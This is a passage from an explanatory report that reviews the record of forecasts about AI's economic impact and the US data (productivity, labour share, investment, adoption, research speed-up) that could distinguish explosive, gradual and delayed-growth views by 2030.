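| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |

Survey respondents were fairly accurate about most of the tests but underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold.

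Other enthusiasts overestimated the pace of change. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined AI revenue reaching a rate of about $100 billion a year by 2026. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* puts the most generous count in early 2026 at about $60 billion. But AI agents that write code have advanced about as he expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research, also predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own writers, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, at which two years of the scenario would take about three.

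The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, most for a year ahead. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The hit rate depends partly on how daring the forecasts were, but specialists who chose their own questions were still wrong about a third of the time, usually over just one year.

### False alarms and missed breaks

Forecasters who wrongly expected a break from past economic trends were often right about the technology. Computers improved as fast as Kurzweil expected. In the 1950s and 1960s, some observers also warned that computers and factory automation would destroy huge numbers of jobs, and their warnings led to congressional hearings and a presidential commission. The worry faded in the late 1960s, when unemployment fell to 3.5 percent. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that routine office jobs would decline, and they eventually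 did, while new kinds of work appeared elsewhere.

Forecasters who missed a break in a trend usually assumed that the recent past would continue. That is sensible for anyone whose reputation depends on being right most years, because most years have no such break. An and colleagues suggest that a forecaster may lose more by wrongly predicting a recession than by missing a real one. People who write books about the future probably face the opposite incentive, because few readers want to hear that growth will be 2 percent. People also remember dramatic mistakes better, which is why Frey and Osborne's number is famous while hardly anyone remembers who failed to foresee the productivity boom.

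The harm each error does depends on how people act on the forecast. The hearings of the 1960s cost little. A government that borrowed heavily because it expected AI to make its debts trivial would take a much larger risk, and FAI warns the United States against doing so. But if very fast growth or mass unemployment came, a government that had planned only for normal times might have no way to tax the new income or support people who had lost their jobs.

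### How far the record applies to general AI

None of these forecasts has been tested in an economy where machines can do nearly all cognitive work. When computers took over part of an office job, the worker could do the rest of it or move to another job that needed a person. General AI would leave far fewer such jobs, so the false alarms about employment are a poor guide to that stage. They are a better guide to the years before it, when AI does some tasks well and firms are still working out how to use it.

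Kurzweil's failed prediction is similarly limited as evidence. He expected growth to speed up steadily as computers improved, long before they matched people, and that did not happen. This is evidence against the view that a gradual rise in GDP growth will provide a long warning, but not against models in which growth stays near normal until machines take over the last essential tasks, because those models also imply two decades of ordinary growth.

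In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of all their forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rule did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The rule would fail if general AI changed those trends, which is when people would most need a forecast.

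The institute also could not identify whose long-range views to trust. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about the dangers of the coming century. More of the tournament's questions fall due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent. Both groups made these estimates in 2022, when they also gave such low odds to AI's later test results.

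## The data that would tell the views apart

Past forecasts are a poor guide to an economy with general AI, so the best evidence will have to come from new data as AI improves. Government agencies already publish most of the figures needed. But data can settle a dispute only where the two sides predict different numbers, and their predictions for the next few years are often the same.

Shenk, writing in AI Frontiers in May 2026, traced the gap between forecasts to three disagreements that data can test: which tasks AI can do, how far institutions will slow its use, and whether it can automate research. Shenk judged that the sceptics were ahead so far, but noted that those who expect explosive growth are making claims about later years. They commonly argue that AI's effect is large but delayed.

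### The productivity J-curve

A company that adopts a new technology has to retrain its staff and reorganize its work. Statisticians count the hours this takes, but mostly do not count the improved methods as output. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises, in a J-shaped curve.

Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. The company moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output drops to $9.5 million. A year later they return to their old jobs and, thanks to the redesign, all 100 produce $10.8 million. Measured productivity falls 5 percent and then jumps almost 14 percent, although the real improvement is 8 percent. Official figures for productivity growth can therefore be too low at first and too high in later years.

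The American manufacturers that lost productivity when they first introduced AI fit this pattern. Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, described a similar pattern in July 2026. He said that most companies barely use AI, while some have hired people to work out how to use it and have no extra output yet. Perhaps a tenth have learned how and gained a lot. If that tenth became 20 percent more productive while another fifth lost 5 percent, and all companies were the same size, average productivity would rise by only 1 percent.

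The J-curve cannot hide a large gain for long, though. Hiding one percentage point of growth every year for five years would require companies' uncounted investment in new methods to rise by 5 percent of GDP, about twice what the United States now spends on data centres and the equipment in them.

Some people think the hidden phase is already over. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported a claim that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the J-curve's "harvest phase". One good year is weak evidence, and later figures do not show a clear break.

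### Productivity

If growth were becoming explosive, labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) would both keep accelerating. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, TFP grows 7.3 percent a year by 2030 if AI's effect is extreme, 2.3 percent if it is substantial and 1.2 percent if it is modest, compared with 1 percent without AI. People who expect gradual growth predict numbers near the bottom of that range for decades. If the effect were delayed, TFP would be weak or even fall before rising rapidly.

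According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but by 2.4 percent over the whole year. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent since late 2019, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

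A single quarter of fast growth means little. FAI used data from late 2020 to 2025 to estimate how much quarterly GDP growth normally varies. Growth at an annual rate of 5 percent would be within the usual range, but 10 percent would be well outside the range expected to contain 99 percent of quarters. Five years of data give only a rough range, and the rebound from a recession can also produce a 10 percent quarter. Still, 10 percent is a useful threshold for deciding when to take a surprising number seriously.

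Labour productivity can rise simply because workers get more equipment, or because companies work their staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series that removes both effects. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a think-tank analysis, reports that this series grew 0.07 percent in the four quarters to early 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent. TFP is noisy over a single year, and the J-curve would lower it, but it should be growing faster than this if the economy is close to takeoff.

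In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. Furman, who is slightly more positive, estimated in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expected labour productivity to grow about 2.5 percent a year, not the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

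### The labour share and wages

Most models of explosive growth imply that the labour share falls towards zero. If bottlenecks keep growth gradual, the share should fall slowly or hold steady, because the tasks people still do become more expensive. If the effect is delayed, the share would change little at first. It might look too high for a while, because companies pay wages for reorganising that produces no measured output.

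In the third quarter of 2026 the labour share was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Hourly pay adjusted for inflation rose 0.7 percent over the year, far less than productivity did, while profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7 percent. These figures fit the view that machines are taking income from workers, but the labour share had been falling for decades before generative AI existed.

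The speed of the fall would be more informative. If the official series fell in the same proportion as in the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, it would be about 52 percent in 2030 with a modest effect, 49 percent with a substantial one and 40 percent with an extreme one. Even in the substantial scenario, it would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the United States in the four decades after 1980.

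Shenk proposes using wages to test which tasks AI can do. Daron Acemoglu, whose growth estimate is among the lowest, separates easy tasks, where the steps are clear and success is simple to measure, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. Anton Korinek thinks tasks lie on a continuous range of difficulty and that AI will master progressively harder ones. According to Shenk, falling pay for copywriters and steady pay for nurses, teachers and tradespeople would support Acemoglu. Shrinking wage gaps between occupations would support Korinek if they shrank faster than retraining could explain, but in May 2026 the gaps were not shrinking.

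This test is flawed because the extreme scenario produces the same pattern that Shenk assigns to Acemoglu's view. Office workers' pay drops and electricians' pay rises by a third, even though the economy is growing 15 percent a year. Comparing pay across different kinds of mental work would be more revealing. If pay fell as quickly for doctors and senior lawyers as for copywriters, AI would be doing the hard tasks too.

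There is little data so far to compare the views against. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, but small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole.

### Investment

An investment boom in its early years does little to tell the views apart. Explosive growth requires enormous investment, and so does a delayed effect, since companies must build before they can benefit. If AI's gains are small or slow, investment should fall back, but only after companies see disappointing returns.

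The current AI investment boom is large. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. Business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects spending of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*.

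Yet Furman estimates that the building boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to domestic production. The stock market boom has also encouraged people to spend more, and including this effect doubles his estimate to 0.6 percent.

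Furman got these numbers by running the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the boom, and he warns that it is only one model. The simulation leaves out productivity gains from AI, so the 0.6 percent is extra demand, which could disappear if investors lost confidence. Furman thinks productivity gains are starting to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Spending on new factories, adjusted for construction costs, fell 22 percent in a year. If machines were about to start building more machines on a large scale, factory construction should be rising.

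Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer what technology companies expect from their spending, which could bankrupt them unless their profits grow to match. They calculate that investment on this scale makes sense if companies see a chance of a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This estimate reflects what the companies hope for, much as interest rates reflect what bond investors expect, and companies have overbuilt before.

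More investment alone would not raise growth to 30 percent. In the simple model of full automation, that would require each dollar of capital to produce far more than it does now. A rise in output per dollar of capital would therefore be a better warning sign than the size of the building boom.

### Adoption

Shenk's question about institutions is essentially about who uses AI and how much. Forecasters at the OECD expect licensing, liability and inertia to slow its spread, while Goldman Sachs expects businesses to pay for whatever works. Explosive growth requires rapid adoption almost everywhere, including hospitals and building sites, with AI doing much of the work alone. If adoption stalls in such places, that would be consistent with gradual growth. If the effect is delayed, wide adoption would come first and higher productivity some years later.

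The 18 percent of US firms that used AI in late 2025 employed 32 percent of workers. Shenk notes that adoption was still below 10 percent in most sectors. Use is also light. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI was used in 5.7 percent of working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024, and that only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day.

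These figures predate most of the agents that can finish a day's programming alone. Two measurements are also too few to establish the trend. If the share of hours keeps rising by the same number of percentage points, it will be a fifth or less by 2030, but if it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will be half or more.

The most useful figure to watch is the share of hours in sectors with strict rules, such as health care. Electricity took about 40 years to spread through the economy, and computers took about 20. AI could spread faster if, as Shenk suggests, it does some of the paperwork that slows its own approval, but regulators would have to allow this.

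### Research

Long-run growth depends most on whether AI can automate research. If it can, progress should come to depend on how much computing power researchers have rather than how many of them there are, and each dollar spent on research should buy more progress. If ideas keep getting harder to find and AI helps only a little, each dollar should keep buying less, as it has for decades. If AI's effect on research is delayed, it might appear inside laboratories long before it raises the number of patents or approved drugs.

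In May 2026 Shenk found no sign of a change in the usual statistics. Patents per American researcher showed no clear upturn, drug approvals took as long as before, and scientific papers were becoming less disruptive. But these measures respond slowly. Carollo and colleagues give examples of AI already speeding up research, including AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the coding tools that AI researchers use.

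The best evidence of faster research comes from AI research itself. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (The Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

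METR's researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen only about 20 percent without AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

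This is the strongest current evidence for the feedback that explosive growth depends on, but it covers one company and tasks with clear right answers. It also measures speed, not progress per dollar. If a company improved its models twice as fast by spending three times as much on research, each dollar would buy a third less progress. To show that the feedback sustains itself, researchers would need to find that the pace keeps rising without requiring a faster rise in spending.

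### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tried to combine several measures into a test for an approaching economic singularity. He starts from a model in which information technology improves rapidly and replaces workers fairly easily. In a typical simulation, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour is 1.25.

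The elasticity matters because it determines whether better machines earn a larger or smaller part of income:

capital's income ÷ labour's income = constant × (effective capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 0.2. If effective capital per worker grows 10 percent a year, the ratio of capital's share to labor's doubles in about 36 years, which takes capital's share from a third to a half. New investment would speed this up. The higher share would raise what the same technical progress adds to growth from 3.3 to 5 percentage points a year, if all capital is of this kind. With σ below one, the exponent is negative, so capital's share would fall and growth would slow.

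Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* reports that when he checked them, four of the six were evidence against one. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing when it should have been speeding up. He concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on a discussion forum. Nordhaus revised his paper in January 2017 and published it in 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

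Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows his indicators with monthly updates and fixed rules for grading the evidence. Recent data on five of the signs look more favourable to a singularity than Nordhaus's results did:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Recent US evidence |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Most estimates of the elasticity are still below one |
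| Productivity growth speeds up | 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent |
| Capital's share of income rises | Labour share at its lowest since 1947 |
| Capital grows faster than output | Business investment at its highest share of GDP since 1982 |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Data-centre spending rising while other investment shrinks |

The case is weaker than it looks in the table. Productivity growth has only returned to its long-run average, the labour share was falling long before AI could have caused it, and an investment boom can end. The tests also rely on signs of a singularity appearing gradually. If weak links delay the acceleration, an economy could fail most of Nordhaus's tests and still be heading for explosive growth.

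### A small effect or an early stage

Present data fit both a technology that will never matter much and the first years of one that will transform the economy. A rough calculation shows why. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of labour tasks, that people used it for a tenth of that work, and that it raised productivity there by roughly 40 percent. Their formula then gives a total gain so far of:

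0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.3 percent

AI's estimated contribution to output is too small for statisticians to detect reliably. In December, a routine revision by the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised third-quarter output growth by 1.2 percentage points at an annual rate. That raised the level of output by 0.3 percent, which is as much as AI's entire estimated contribution.

By the same formula, if AI could affect half of all labour tasks and people used it for 60 percent of that work, the gain would be about 21 times as large, even if AI helped no more on each task than it does now. Weak productivity data in 2026 are therefore poor evidence against large effects in 2030, though they would be much better evidence if AI use were already widespread.

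### Readings to look for by 2030

The views should be easier to tell apart by about 2030. The thresholds in this table are rough, and several readings together would be much stronger evidence than any one alone.

| Measure | Against explosive growth | Against gradual growth | Against a delayed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | Still about 1 percent a year | Above 4 percent for two years or more | Still about 1 percent after several years of heavy AI use |
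| Labour share | Above 50 percent | Close to 40 percent | Steady after several years of heavy AI use |
| Investment | Back to its share of GDP before the boom | Rising fast in factories, robots and power as well as data centres | Falling because companies abandon AI projects |
| Adoption | Stalled in health care, education and construction | Rapid in those sectors, with AI mostly working alone | Wide and deep for years with no gain in output |
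| Research | Each dollar buys less progress, as before | Progress rises with computing power, not staff | AI laboratories speed up but other research does not |

Data from 2030 that point against explosive growth would count fully only if AI could by then do nearly all cognitive work and had been able to for a few years. Otherwise, slow growth would show that general AI was late or that ordinary AI had modest effects, which many supporters of the explosive view could accept. But if AI passed every test of cognitive ability and robots were cheap, and GDP still grew only 2 or 3 percent a year, their main argument would be seriously weakened.

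Very fast growth would not prove the explosive view right either, because it could come from a large one-off gain with bottlenecks still in place, as in the extreme scenario. Such a gain would refute the prediction that growth stays gradual, but not the theory of weak links behind it. To tell the two views apart, economists would need to see whether growth kept rising in the following years or fell back once firms had automated the tasks that AI could do. None of these figures would show whether established firms were losing their advantage. Firm entry and market concentration are better guides to that.

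The claim that nobody can forecast AI's effects can also be tested. In 2030, researchers could measure how much work AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps, then put those numbers into models published in 2026. If the models' results came close to actual growth and wages, conditional forecasts would have proved useful even though nobody knew the conditions in advance. If the results were badly wrong despite correct inputs, skeptics of such forecasts would have much better evidence than they have now.
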